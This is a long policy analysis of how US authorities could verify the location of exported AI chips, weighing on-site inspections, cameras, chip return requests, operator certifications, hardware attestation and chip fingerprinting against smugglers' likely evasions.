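More money for inspections will not help if nobody follows up on the visits. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security's Enforcement Efforts* (2026) examined 642 post-shipment checks that BIS had approved for exports to China and Hong Kong in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. That is about one check for every 14,600 exports, though the export total includes many goods that need no license.

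Of the 642 checks, 99 were still open in BIS's computer system, and officers had never carried out 23 of those 99. Half of the other 76 had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases, staff had failed to put Chinese companies with unsatisfactory results on a watch list. The system cannot alert anyone to an overdue check, and managers learned of the backlog only from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations and is working on them.

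Officers also need permission, because they have no police powers abroad. A company can turn them away unless local law or a license condition obliges it to cooperate, and the host government can object to the visit. In China, visits go through the Ministry of Commerce, which can delay or refuse them. BIS rates a check as "unverified" if the company does not cooperate, the officer cannot get into the building or nobody can find the company. BIS can then restrict future exports to that company, which puts pressure on a cloud provider that wants more chips but not on a shell company that has already sold the ones it received.

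Chipmakers can also inspect sites. In 2025, US officials were looking into Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that had bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. Nvidia said its staff had visited several Megaspeed sites and found no sign of diversion. Nvidia's engineers should be better than a government officer at recognizing a fake server, but Nvidia profits from selling to the customers it inspects. How much such a visit establishes depends on who chose the machines to inspect and how the staff tested them.

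### Periodic or unannounced visits

The March version of the Chip Security Act calls its on-site audits "periodic". Rehman objects that the word does not require random timing, and that a company with advance notice can move incriminating objects before the auditors arrive. Rehman wants random or very short-notice visits, alongside scheduled ones, as in nuclear inspections.

A company that has smuggled its chips abroad usually has to bring chips in before an inspection, because their absence would incriminate it. Returning 2,107 servers from China, at about 130 kg each, would mean moving some 270 tons of contraband across borders. Borrowing chips from a nearby data center is easier, and the company may be able to arrange it with a few weeks' notice, but probably not with a day's notice.

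Short notice is less effective against replicas that are already in the warehouse. In the Super Micro case, the dummies had been there for the August audit, and the work recorded in December was mostly changing labels. A surprise visit might have found the wrong serial numbers on the boxes, but with the right labels in place, only a technical test would have exposed the dummies.

Unpredictable visits also make it harder for short-lived companies to avoid inspection. If BIS visits every January, a shell company can receive its chips in February, sell them and close before the next visit. If BIS instead visits at random, with a one-in-twelve chance each month, it still averages one visit a year, but the company has a 23 percent chance of a visit within three months, compared with zero under the fixed schedule.

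Giving notice is practical because data centers restrict entry to protect their customers, someone has to escort the visitors, and host governments may insist on advance warning. The paperwork in Avellar and Grunewald's first step also reveals that a visit is coming. To avoid this, companies could file their inventories and the names of their representatives regularly, whether or not BIS plans a visit. Inspectors could then arrive at a day's notice with current documents.

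Avellar and Grunewald allow for both announced and surprise visits, depending on the company's risk and record. The bill does not prohibit surprise visits, so Commerce could require them in its regulations if Congress keeps the audit option.

### What inspectors missed in Iraq

Nuclear inspectors learned in Iraq that accurate inspections of declared sites can miss the main violation. In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and accounted for the material there. At the same time, Iraq was running a secret weapons program, partly in other buildings at a research center near Baghdad that the inspectors visited. The program's extent became clear only after the Gulf War of 1991.

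Avellar and Grunewald attribute the failure partly to inspectors mechanically checking one facility at a time. The IAEA later began to assess each country as a whole, using a broad range of information about its nuclear capabilities. Since 1997, it has also negotiated additional agreements that give inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. The equivalent for chips would be to combine visits with trade data, company records and tips, and to look at companies that never declared a data center. Tavenner reports a similar view from CSET, which recommends physical inspections to supplement pings, especially to follow up on suspicious results.

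In one respect, chips are easier to control than uranium. Inspectors in Iraq could account for all the declared material because much of the secret program used material that Iraq had never declared. Advanced AI chips, by contrast, are made by only a few companies, which know how many they have sold. If a registry tracked every chip from the factory onward, each chip in an illegal cluster in China would be missing from its registered location, and an inspector could discover that without entering China. No such registry exists, and many chips pass through resellers whose records BIS does not see.

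In other respects, chips are harder to inspect than nuclear material. Enriching uranium leaves traces that inspectors can detect in dust, but removing a server leaves no such trace, and a replica can take its place. Many private companies hold chips, and some of these companies exist for only a few months. The IAEA also inspects under agreements that give it a legal right of access, whereas BIS depends on the consent of companies and governments abroad.

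## Can chips be inspected without a visit?

BIS has only about a dozen officers to send abroad. Avellar and Grunewald describe three cheaper substitutes for visits: fixed cameras, video walkthroughs directed by a remote auditor, and orders to send specific chips in for inspection. All three give the company under suspicion some control over what the inspector sees.

### Fixed cameras

In a remote video inspection, the company connects to a BIS-approved video platform and shows the auditor the outside of the building, the server rooms, the rack labels, the serial numbers and screenshots from the software that manages the chips. The chips are inside closed servers, so a camera on the wall mostly shows labels.

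Fixed cameras are better at showing that nothing has left since the last visit. Nuclear inspectors call this continuity of knowledge. An inspector could visit once, open a random sample of servers and have their chips sign a message. If cameras then watch the racks and exits for a year and no server leaves, the result of the visit still holds.

The IAEA had more than 1,400 surveillance cameras around the world in 2016. Its newer model has long-lasting batteries, three layers of cryptographic protection and a housing that reveals tampering. The image sensor and the secret keys are inside a protected core, which makes it hard to insert false images before the camera signs them. Some cameras transmit images in real time, and others store them until an inspector comes. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) lists routine remote transmission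 from reactors in the United Arab Emirates among the procedures approved in the year to June 2025.

Companies cannot buy these cameras. Avellar and Grunewald suggest a commercial model, the Axis Q6078-E, which keeps an identity certificate in secure hardware. They found no confirmation that it also embeds the time and location in its video.

An auditor can use such a certificate to check which camera produced the footage and whether anyone altered it afterwards, but not where the camera was. A company could move the camera from Malaysia to Shenzhen, and its signatures would still be valid. Coordinates embedded in the footage add little evidence of location, because they usually come from a satellite receiver, which the company can spoof.

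The evidence of a fixed camera's location comes from the inspector who installed it, so the method requires a first visit but replaces later ones. Avellar and Grunewald want each camera to be in view of at least one other, so that any attempt to move or cover it is recorded.

Remote inspection also needs the host's continuing consent. Iran removed IAEA cameras in 2022, and Asharq Al-Awsat's *IAEA Affirms Reinstalling Surveillance Cameras in Iran* describes their return as part of a deal with Iran's atomic energy organization.

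### A laser perimeter for server halls

Avellar and Grunewald suggest combining cameras with laser scanners, so that a forger would have to deceive several independent systems at once. They base this on a system that Sequeira, Wolfart and colleagues (2021), in *Laser Curtain for Containment and Tracking*, designed for stores of spent reactor fuel. Each scanner times the reflections of its laser pulses to measure the distance to objects up to 200 m away, to within 3 cm. A local server combines the data into a three-dimensional picture and divides it into zones. If an object above a chosen size enters a zone, the system records the event and can trigger a camera. Inspectors then compare the events with the movements the operator has declared.

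The system suits a fuel store because hardly anything there moves. Germany expected to store more than 1,000 casks that would stay almost still for decades. In a server hall, by contrast, technicians walk between the racks every day and carry parts in and out.

A plutonium store at a reprocessing plant is a closer match. *Using Laser Scanners as Smart Sensors to Detect and Categorize Entry/Exit Events* (Richir, Dransart and Buchet, 2017) describes two scanners above the store's entrance, which are part of a system that lets staff go in when no inspector is present. *Laser based Monitoring of UF6 cylinders* describes another system, which tracks cylinders of uranium hexafluoride as they move around an enrichment plant.

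A version for data centers would have to cover every exit, including the loading dock. Its software would need to distinguish a server from a trolley of cables and match each removal to a repair record. The system would also miss small objects. The scanner that Sequeira and colleagues used spreads 32 beams over 40 degrees, so at 20 m the beams are about 45 cm apart on average. A 130 kg server could hardly get past, but a technician could carry out a single accelerator in a bag, so inspectors would also have to put tamper-evident seals on the servers.

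### Walkthroughs directed by an auditor

Where fixed cameras are impractical, an employee can carry a camera through the building while the auditor gives instructions over a live connection. The auditor might ask the employee to go to a certain rack, open the third server from the top and show the serial numbers inside. The auditor also reads out a code, which the employee writes down and holds up to the camera.

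The code proves that the company made the video after the auditor chose the code. A signed timestamp from an independent service proves that the video existed by a certain time. Together they rule out an old recording. A timestamp from the company's own camera is weaker, because it depends on a clock the company may control. Unpredictable instructions also make it harder for the company to prepare a few convincing racks in advance.

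However, these safeguards only prove that the video is live. Suppose the Malaysian company from the earlier example has moved its 1,000 chips to Shenzhen. Its staff can hold the walkthrough there, show the real chips with the right serial numbers, and follow every instruction. Only the claim that the building is in Malaysia would be false. Checking more chips would not reveal the move, since none are missing.

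To confirm the location, the auditor could ask for an unbroken video from the street to the rack and compare it with satellite images and photographs from an earlier visit. But a single interruption would be enough for the company to switch buildings, and it could plausibly blame a lost mobile connection at the door of the server hall.

### Synthetic video

An unbroken video shot is convincing only if the footage is real. Avellar and Grunewald consider AI-generated video a significant threat because a company could replace the live feed with synthetic footage of a compliant site.

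An auditor in late 2026 should expect faked live video to be at least as good as the public demonstrations from 2025. In August 2025, Google DeepMind presented Genie 3, which generated a scene at 24 frames per second as a user moved through it. The scene stayed consistent for a few minutes, and text in it was often legible only if the user had specified it in advance. A few weeks earlier, the startup Decart had presented MirageLSD, which altered a live camera feed in real time. There seem to be no published tests of whether current systems could deceive an auditor during an hour-long video tour of a data center with hundreds of legible serial numbers, so it would be unwise to rely on visible glitches to reveal a fake.

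A smuggler could edit live video of a real building instead of generating the whole scene. In Shenzhen, it would be enough to alter the street outside and any Chinese signs, while a warehouse of dummy servers would need only its labels altered. The employees would be real, so their response to an unexpected instruction would look right. The auditor can make editing harder, for example by asking someone to pass a hand in front of a label or tilt it under a flashlight, but software may eventually handle that too.

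A camera that signs its own images is a better defense, because any later change invalidates the signature. A forger would instead have to fake the scene in front of the camera, perhaps with a high-resolution screen, and a laser scanner could detect that the screen is flat. However, signing would not stop someone from submitting genuine footage of the wrong building.

### Sending in a chosen chip

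The third substitute brings the chip to the inspector. Avellar and Grunewald propose this procedure:

1. BIS or an accredited auditor draws serial numbers at random from a central registry, which BIS would first have to create.
2. The owner has 24 to 48 hours to ship each chosen chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office, using an established courier such as FedEx, DHL or UPS.
3. Staff there compare the chip with export and inventory records and look for swapped labels and replicas.
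4. BIS sends the chip back. In the meantime, the owner can use a replacement from a BIS reserve.

If a chip arrives late, shows signs of tampering or does not arrive at all, BIS investigates or sends an inspector.

The examination can be more thorough than one in a warehouse, because the chip is away from the company's staff and network. The office would have to do more than read the label, because the owner of a requested chip that is in Shenzhen could buy another of the same model in Malaysia and copy the serial number onto it. The office would need equipment to power the chip and have it sign a message with its identity key. If smugglers had extracted the key, the hardware fingerprints that Tee and Happel propose might expose the substitute, provided BIS had measured the original beforehand.

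US embassies are not set up to test AI chips. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that the embassies would need secure storage and trained staff, and suggest starting in a few high-risk places such as Singapore, Thailand and Malaysia.

### What the deadline proves

Examining the chip at the embassy establishes what it is, but only the deadline indicates where it was when the request arrived. As with a ping, the chip cannot have come from farther away than it could travel in the time. A plane flies from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur in about four hours, so a 24-hour limit rules out very few places. The evidence comes from the practical difficulty of getting a smuggled chip to the embassy in time. The smuggler has to find one particular chip, remove it and get it through two countries' customs, without knowing in advance which chip BIS will choose.

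These obstacles are smaller near a border. Suppose a company has a license for a data center in Hanoi but keeps the chips in Nanning, in southern China, about 390 km away by road. The times below are rough estimates.

| Step | Chip in Hanoi | Chip in Nanning |
|---|---|---|
| Stop the server and remove the chip | 2 hours | 2 hours |
| Drive to the border | None | 3 hours |
| Wait for the crossing to open | None | 0 to 12 hours |
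| Cross the border | None | 1 hour |
| Drive to the US embassy in Hanoi | 1 hour | 3 hours |
| Total | 3 hours | 9 to 21 hours |

The smuggler can meet the 24-hour deadline, and would have more than a day to spare with a 48-hour one. A six-hour deadline would distinguish the two cases, but it could be too short for an honest company with a job running. *Characterizing GPU Resilience and Impact on AI/HPC Systems* (Cui, Patke and colleagues, 2025) reports that waiting for jobs to finish, servicing a server and restarting it can take up to 48 hours at one US computing center. An operator can stop a job sooner, but loses any unsaved work.

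If the courier collected the chip at the licensed address, BIS would have an independent record of where the shipment began. This would stop a company from mailing the chip from another country, but the company could still drive it to Hanoi before the pickup.

Return requests work better against brokers than against companies that run their own clusters across the border. A broker who has sold chips to dozens of buyers in China can hardly get a particular chip back within two days. A company with its own cluster can retrieve the chip in time, but it has to smuggle one across the border for each request. If customs officers caught 5 percent of these chips, a company that received 20 requests would have a 64 percent chance of losing at least one.

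### How much disruption a request causes

Avellar and Grunewald argue that return requests would add little work, because data centers already replace broken chips. They cite a yearly replacement rate of 0.45 percent at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois.

The 0.45 percent figure is based on very few replacements. Cui and colleagues had 11.7 million chip-hours of data from the center's 1,056 chips, or about 1,340 chip-years. At that rate, about six chips would have been replaced, so the true rate could easily be half or twice as high. The H100s contributed only 146 days of data.

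The amount of extra work also depends on the number of requests. Under the sampling rule for inspections, BIS would need about 59 random requests to be fairly sure of noticing that 5 percent of the chips were missing. At a site with 10,000 chips, the Illinois rate implies roughly 45 removals a year, and the requests would more than double that. But if all the chips were gone, one request would be enough.

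The work needed to remove a chip, which the replacement rate doesn't measure, depends on how the chip is mounted. A technician can pull an accelerator on a plug-in card out of its slot in minutes, but some modern accelerators share a board with other chips. The 608 H100s in Illinois, for example, were part of GH200 units, which combine the accelerator with a general-purpose processor.

Chips in Nvidia's GB200 NVL72 rack are even harder to send in. The rack has 72 accelerators in 18 liquid-cooled trays. The accelerators are soldered to boards that each hold two accelerators and a processor. To send in one chip, the operator would have to disconnect a tray from the cooling system and ship at least the board, removing two accelerators from service, or four if it sent the whole tray. The embassy would then need a matching power supply and liquid cooling to test them. For such racks, the Illinois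 figure is poor evidence that requests would cause little disruption, and testing the chips on site may be more practical.

### Whether these methods are secure enough

Avellar and Grunewald rate return requests as highly effective, meaning that brokers, companies that buy through intermediaries and well-resourced buyers with links to a state would all find them hard to evade. They rate both kinds of video inspection as moderately effective, and say that all these ratings are their own untested judgment. CSET reached a less favorable conclusion. Feldgoise told Tavenner that mail-in and video inspections both fall short on security.

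CSET's view is more convincing for state-linked buyers, who could afford to bring chips back across a border or supply good substitutes. The "high" rating seems fair for brokers who have already sold the chips.

Part of the disagreement comes from how the methods would be used. Avellar and Grunewald want to combine several imperfect checks. CSET recommends that BIS initially let companies choose any method that meets its criteria. A smuggler given that choice would pick the method that is easiest to cheat, so each method would have to be secure on its own.

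Udinmwen (2026), in *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, reports that cloud companies outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence verification software, and that Nvidia will also send inspectors to their sites. Return requests could help decide which sites to inspect first, since a company that cannot produce one randomly chosen chip within two days is a good candidate.

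## What is a data center's attestation worth?

BIS could ask every site for an attestation each month, since it requires only a statement rather than the officer, courier or camera needed for an inspection. In debates about chip exports, "attestation" can mean two very different things. An operator certification is a company's declaration that specified chips are at a specified site under its control, with only the company's word to support it. A hardware attestation is a message about a device's identity and the software it runs, which the device signs with its own key. This message is hard to forge, but it doesn't include the device's location.

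### What American operators would certify

The Chip Security Act, which is not yet law, would let some companies certify their own chips. A July 2025 draft, the House Rules Committee's *Chip Security Act* (2025), accepted "periodic certifications" by companies headquartered in the United States and by their subsidiaries. A later version offered by Representative Bill Huizenga in June 2026, the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), uses the term "periodic attestations" instead, but it does not require hardware to sign anything.

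Under the June text, the company confirms that all its covered chips are "accounted for". Commerce must also find that the company verifiably certifies that it has continuous and sufficiently secure control of the chips, including their operation, repair and disposal. Outside technicians may repair the chips only under the company's direct supervision.

The 2025 draft mentioned only control and operation, and the additions close gaps. Data centers regularly replace broken chips, and a dishonest technician could record working chips as broken. Retired chips are also a risk. Maarten Bron of the test-equipment company Keysight told Semiconductor Engineering that someone who extracted the security data from a decommissioned chip could in theory give that chip's identity to another processor.

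The wording still leaves two points unclear. Only the audit option refers to an approved destination, so a company that moved 1,000 chips from Malaysia to Thailand without permission could truthfully attest that it had accounted for all of them. The June text also lets Commerce accept attestations from other companies it considers reliable, but the condition about continuous control covers only American companies and their subsidiaries, so it is unclear what a reliable foreign company would have to certify. Commerce could settle both points in its regulations.

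### The Validated End User program

BIS has already written more detailed duties for its Data Center Validated End User program, which spares approved companies from applying for a license for each shipment. When the program began, Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that four agencies would examine an applicant's compliance record, business relationships, technology plans and willingness to admit US inspectors. BIS also expected strong physical and digital security, and planned to list each approved data center by name and location in its regulations.

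As of May 2026, the regulations that BIS published gave an approved company these duties:

- Before the first shipment, it certifies to the exporter how it will use the chips and that it will follow the program's rules. The required statement, which CustomsMobile reproduces, includes consent to on-site reviews by US officials.
- It uses the chips only in its own facilities at authorized places. It needs separate permission to send them anywhere except another of its approved sites.
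- By January 15 and July 15 each year, it sends BIS a record of its current inventory and the dates on which the chips arrived. If its authorization covers a single country, it also lists its customers.
- It promptly reports any material change, and it opens its records to BIS on request.

Companies that re-export chips to an approved data center also report the quantities, so BIS can compare their figures with the data center's. If a distributor in Singapore reports delivering 2,000 chips and the data center lists 1,900, someone has to explain the difference. But after the delivery, only the data center reports whether the chips are still there. If a chip disappears on January 1, the next report that should show the loss is due on July 15, about six and a half months later. The reporting clause also does not mention serial numbers, which BIS would need to choose chips at random for inspection.

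It is unclear which of these duties still apply. In January 2025, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme for advanced chips, changed the program. BIS never enforced the rule and announced in May 2025 that it would rescind it, but the law firm Pillsbury later pointed out that the rule remained legally in effect. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026, through *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which also amends the part of the regulations containing the program. Its summary does not mention Validated End Users. BIS created the data-center program before the AI Diffusion Rule, so an earlier version may well survive.

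Like the bill, the November rule relies on a company's nationality. It exempts US-headquartered companies from the new license requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) explains that the exemption depends on reports from the exporter, reexporter or transferor. Those reports can show who received the chips, but a seller seldom knows where the chips are a year later.

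### What the signer could lose

A company has good reason to certify honestly if a lie would probably be discovered and the penalty would outweigh the gain. The June text would treat any violation as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that law, BIS can impose civil penalties of up to twice the value of a transaction, and courts can impose prison sentences of up to 20 years.

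Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) describes several recent penalties. Applied Materials, which makes equipment for chip factories, agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million over unlicensed re-exports, the most the law allowed. Cadence Design Systems, which makes chip-design software, pleaded guilty to export violations and faced penalties and forfeitures of $140 million. BIS said that Cadence had reason to know that one customer was an alias of a blacklisted Chinese defense university. Bosch received a penalty of about $36 million even though it had reported its own violations. These cases show that BIS can penalize large companies heavily and that a company can be liable for missing warning signs, though none of them involved a false chip inventory.

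BIS can also withdraw privileges, which a cloud company that needs new chips every year may fear more than a fine. At the end of 2025, BIS removed three Chinese facilities from the wider Validated End User program.

A simple calculation shows how much the signer's future matters. Let V be the value of the chips, g the extra profit from selling them in China as a share of V, p the probability of discovery, and L the future profit that the company would lose if BIS cut it off. With the maximum civil penalty, smuggling does not pay if

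p(2V + L) > gV.

Suppose g is 0.5. If the company has no future business to lose (L = 0), the probability of discovery must exceed 25 percent to deter it. If it would also lose future profits of 8V, the probability only has to exceed 5 percent. If the company vanishes before BIS can collect, it loses neither 2V nor L, so even certain discovery does not deter it.

The law also applies to foreign resellers. Avellar and Grunewald note that BIS can fine them on its own authority, but arresting them abroad requires an indictment and extradition. Chipmakers and server builders are not responsible for what happens after a resale unless they know that the reseller plans to divert the chips, though they are not allowed to deliberately ignore warning signs. Liability is therefore hardest to enforce against the small resellers and shell companies that many smuggled chips pass through.

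A company can also certify a wrong count in good faith. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that a co-founder and another insider worked against the company's own compliance team. If that team had certified its August 2025 count, it would have unknowingly vouched for 2,107 servers that included the dummies. A company with headquarters in the United States is easier to punish, but its employees can still deceive it.

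Outside auditors can visit the site and check a certification against other companies' documents. Avellar and Grunewald suggest following a random sample of chips through licenses, purchase orders, invoices, shipping papers, carriers' tracking data and warehouse receipts. A smuggler who forges one document then has to make it match the rest. But Avellar and Grunewald rate the method's effectiveness as low, because companies can forge documents and obscure their ownership. The documents also track chips only as far as the receiving warehouse, and chips can leave it without any paperwork.

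Certification is therefore a reasonable check on the large cloud companies that IAPS would class as minimally adversarial. It offers almost no protection against a shell company, which can sign a false certification because it does not expect to exist by the time BIS reads the report.

### How a chip signs for itself

Hardware attestation makes BIS less dependent on the company's word. O'Gara and colleagues describe the general procedure. For an AI chip, it works like this:

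1. At the factory, the chip receives or generates a secret identity key. The maker signs a certificate that links the matching public key to that chip.
2. The verifier sends the chip a random challenge.
3. A protected part of the chip computes a hash of its firmware and settings, a short number that changes if anyone alters a single bit. Engineers call this the measurement.
4. The chip signs the challenge and the measurement together.
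5. The verifier checks the signature with the chip's public key, and the certificate with the maker's. It then compares the measurement with the maker's list of approved firmware.

In symbols, the chip returns the measurement m together with the signature

s = Sign(k, c ‖ m),

where k is the secret key, c is the challenge, and ‖ means that the chip joins c and m into one message. The challenge stops a company from replaying an old answer, and the certificate stops it from inventing a key. The measurement matters because altered firmware could sign whatever the company wanted.

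Nothing in this message depends on where the chip is, so the Malaysian company's 1,000 chips could return valid answers from Shenzhen. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) makes the same point about Nvidia's confidential computing features, which protect a customer's data from whoever runs the machine. They provide a hardware identity and signed measurements, but no physical location. Some chipmakers value the keys because they work anywhere. Infineon installs one at the factory so that a customer can confirm a chip is genuine without seeing its paper trail.

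Hardware attestation could still make an operator certification much harder to fake. BIS could require a fresh signature from every chip on the company's list. Super Micro's alleged dummies could not have produced these signatures, and the real chips could have done so only if their new users in China had kept them connected and cooperated with the smugglers every time BIS sent a challenge.

### Adding a location tag

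Someone the verifier trusts has to visit a data center at least once to connect a key with that place. In the simplest arrangement, an inspector tests the chips on site with a trusted laptop and records each chip's key and the hall it is in. When a chip later signs a message, BIS can look up its recorded location.

The inspector can also store the location in the server itself. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip that holds keys and records which software started. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud* (IR 7904), a 2015 report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes an early prototype in which an administrator put a location tag in the TPM. The TPM then included the tag in its signed evidence, and management software ran a customer's programs only on servers with an approved tag.

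NIST wanted to help cloud customers keep their data in a chosen country, so it could assume that the administrator who wrote the location tags was honest. An export-control inspector cannot assume that the server's owner is honest, and anyone with a TPM's owner password can usually change the data stored in it. The inspector would therefore have to sign the tag with a key the owner does not have. The signed tag would also have to identify the specific TPM, so that a copy would not be valid on another server.

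The tag belongs to the server, but the export license covers the accelerators inside it. To connect the two, a verifier would have to collect signatures from the TPM and the accelerators in one exchange and check them against a list of which chips were in which server.

Data Center Execution Assurance, a 2025 design by Rezabek and colleagues, helps cloud customers check whose equipment their program is running on. It combines the processor's attestation with evidence from the TPM and checks that both come from the same machine. If the cloud company vouches for that TPM, the customer knows that the program is running on the company's equipment and not on an attacker's. But the customer still has to trust the company about where that equipment is.

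### When a tagged server moves

If an inspector tags the Malaysian company's 125 servers and the company then ships them to Shenzhen, the tags travel with them. Each TPM still reports the Malaysian site with a valid signature, and BIS's records also list the servers there.

| What the company does | What the verifier receives | Alarm? |
|---|---|---|
| Moves whole servers and keeps them connected | Familiar chips with the right tags | No |
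| Moves only the accelerators, into other servers | Familiar chips with a missing or unknown tag | Yes |
| Moves whole servers and keeps them offline | Nothing | Yes, after the next deadline |

A tag is therefore useful mainly against the removal of individual chips, while smugglers usually move whole servers.

Inspectors could give each tag an expiry date. If tags last 90 days, a server that leaves the site at a random time keeps a valid tag for another 45 days on average. But every site then needs a visit four times a year, which removes most of the savings. The TPM could instead erase the tag when the server loses power. A smuggler might get around this by keeping the server powered with a small battery, and an honest company would need a new visit whenever it unplugged a server for repairs.

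### Inventory software and neighbor checks

Operators already have software that tracks their chips continuously. O'Gara and colleagues mention two Nvidia programs, DCGM for managing clusters and UFM for managing networks. They can list a cluster's processors and their connections, so an operator can spot a missing chip long before a half-yearly report is due.

This may be the easiest solution for a cooperative company. But the software runs on the operator's own machines, and O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether a regulator could rely on it without giving operators easy ways to tamper with it. Clusters also differ in layout and use equipment from several suppliers, each with its own management tools, so BIS could not expect one program to work at every site.

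PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* reports that Nvidia's optional monitoring service can also indicate which country a chip is in. PC Gamer's *Nvidia has built location tracking tech* cites a Reuters report that the service uses the chips' confidential-computing features and estimates location from the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers, so the evidence of location comes from timing rather than from the inventory.

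Neighbor checks, such as Tehranipoor's, confirm that a group of machines is still together but don't show where it is. They can be precise, because the fastest copper links between accelerators are only a few meters long. If two chips are exchanging data directly over such a link, they are in the same rack or in racks next to each other.

O'Gara and colleagues describe a stricter version called a fixed set. Each chip in the set connects at high speed only to the other members, and shuts down if it detects that someone has changed its firmware or added an outside chip. They discuss it as a way to limit the size of training clusters, but it would also make stolen chips less valuable, because a buyer who got eight chips from one set and eight from another could not easily combine them to train a large model.

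Repairs complicate both kinds of check. At the Illinois replacement rate, a site with 10,000 chips replaces one about every eight days. If the operator can approve replacements, it can also approve chips that do not belong there. If only BIS or the chipmaker can approve replacements, a server may stand idle until one of them does. O'Gara and colleagues list how to replace broken hardware securely as an open question.

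A group can be located if one of its members is fixed in place. The verifier could attach a sealed module with its own key to the wall of the server hall and have it challenge the servers. If a server answers within one microsecond, not counting its chip's processing time, it is at most 100 m of cable away. The module works like a landmark server, but because it is in the same building, it could confirm the exact site instead of just the country. However, a chip normally takes far longer than a microsecond to sign a message, and any variation in that time adds to the possible distance. Ten microseconds of variation would allow another kilometer of cable. That would still be far more precise than timing over the internet, but the verifier would have to install and protect a module at every site.

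### If someone extracts the key

All these schemes fail if the owner can extract a chip's secret key and put it in another device. Delay-based verification would fail too, because a cheap computer in Malaysia could use the key to answer pings for an accelerator in Shenzhen.

Tee and Happel point out that Nvidia did not design its confidential computing to withstand advanced attacks by someone with physical access. They cite focused ion beams and laser microscopes as tools that might extract keys from a chip. Some attacks on other processors are much cheaper. In October 2025, researchers recovered attestation keys from Intel server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Their attack, TEE.fail, intercepted data on its way to the memory, without opening the processor.

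Tee and Happel therefore propose identifying a chip by small physical differences left by manufacturing. *DRAWNAPART* (Laor, Mehanna and colleagues, 2022) had already measured such differences to distinguish otherwise identical devices through a web browser. Some of a graphics processor's units are slightly faster than others, so the program made one unit work at a time and recorded how long each drawing took.

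Tee and Happel's program makes the processor's units race to read and increase a shared counter. The number each unit reads depends on when it reaches the counter, and the order differs from chip to chip, so the numbers serve as a fingerprint. A random number called a seed determines which thread in each unit takes part and how long it waits, so every seed produces a different fingerprint. The maker would record each chip's fingerprints for many seeds before selling it. Later, a trusted server would send one of these seeds, compare the answer with the record and measure how long the answer took. The server would use each seed only once, because the owner could store the answer and reuse it.

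They tested the program on 24 Nvidia H200 chips rented through the cloud marketplace vast.ai. Each chip ran it ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs of about 2.9 seconds. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the record and two as the test. The distance between two fingerprints a and b was

d(a, b) = Σ |aᵢ − bᵢ|,

the sum of the differences between their corresponding numbers. Assigning each test run to the chip with the closest recorded fingerprint gave the right answer 98.8 percent of the time. Using the better match from two test runs raised this to 100 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 percent.

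These are good results for a first attempt, but the experiment covered only 24 chips. An accuracy of 98.8 percent would mean 120 wrong identifications if BIS checked 10,000 chips, and accuracy could be lower still, because each chip could be mistaken for any of 9,999 others. With two runs per check, the confidence interval still allows for up to 150 errors in those 10,000 checks. The experiment also tested only how well the program recognizes a chip from a known group, so it did not measure how often an unregistered chip could pass as a registered one.

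Tee and Happel say that the fingerprints' stability still needs testing. The fingerprints would have to survive the shipping, restarts and temperature changes that a chip goes through between the factory and a data center. Registration would also take the maker about 100 minutes per chip, because weekly checks over five years need 260 seeds, with eight runs for each seed.

A smuggler might also learn to predict the answers. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprinting programs, so that a smuggler who has learned to imitate one could still be caught by another. They expect establishing the method's security would take several rounds of attacks and improvements, with help from people who know the chips' internal design.

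*Unprivileged Topology Certificates* proposes another way to identify a processor without the maker's key. The method combines a network location with timing tests of the processor's memory, which an ordinary cloud customer can run on a consumer card. But the paper notes that an opponent can evade methods that estimate an internet address's location from response times.

The biggest obstacle to proving location with Tee and Happel's method may be that each run takes 2.9 seconds. A signal can travel from Singapore to Shenzhen and back in 26 ms, less than 1 percent of that time. An owner who made the program run 1 percent faster, for example by raising the chip's clock speed, would save 29 ms, enough to hide a chip's move between the two cities.

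The fingerprint itself has to arrive quickly. If only the key's answer were timed and the fingerprint were checked separately, a decoy with the stolen key could answer the ping in Malaysia while the real chip computed the fingerprint in Shenzhen. Limiting the hidden distance to 400 km would require knowing the program's fastest possible running time to within 4 ms, or about 0.14 percent of its current running time.

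## Which methods can reach chips already sold?

Once a chip has been sold, most methods that could locate it work only if its owner does something first, such as installing software or letting an inspector in. Most of the rules written so far do not require the owner of an older chip to do either.

### How many chips are already abroad

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* estimates that AI chips sold worldwide by about the start of 2026 had the computing power of more than 15 million Nvidia H100s. It does not split this total by country, but two other sources give rough shares. MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank research note, puts about 75 percent of the world's advanced AI computing power in the United States, 15 percent in China, under 5 percent in the European Union and 5 percent elsewhere. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* covers 482 clusters with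 known locations and puts 77.6 percent in the United States and 10.8 percent in China.

Applying these shares to 15 million puts the equivalent of 3.4 to 3.8 million H100s outside the United States. China has 1.6 to 2.3 million, which leaves roughly 1.5 to 1.7 million in all other countries.

The last figure is the most useful for export controls, because the Chinese total includes chips that Huawei made. It is still only a rough guide. It measures computing power, so an old A100 counts as less than one H100 and a new Blackwell chip as more than two. Both sets of shares draw on Epoch AI's data, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are accurate. A smuggled cluster is also unlikely to be among the 482 located clusters. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* uses customs records for its database of chip imports, but if a chip entered Malaysia legally and left in secret, for example, those records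 would still place it in Malaysia.

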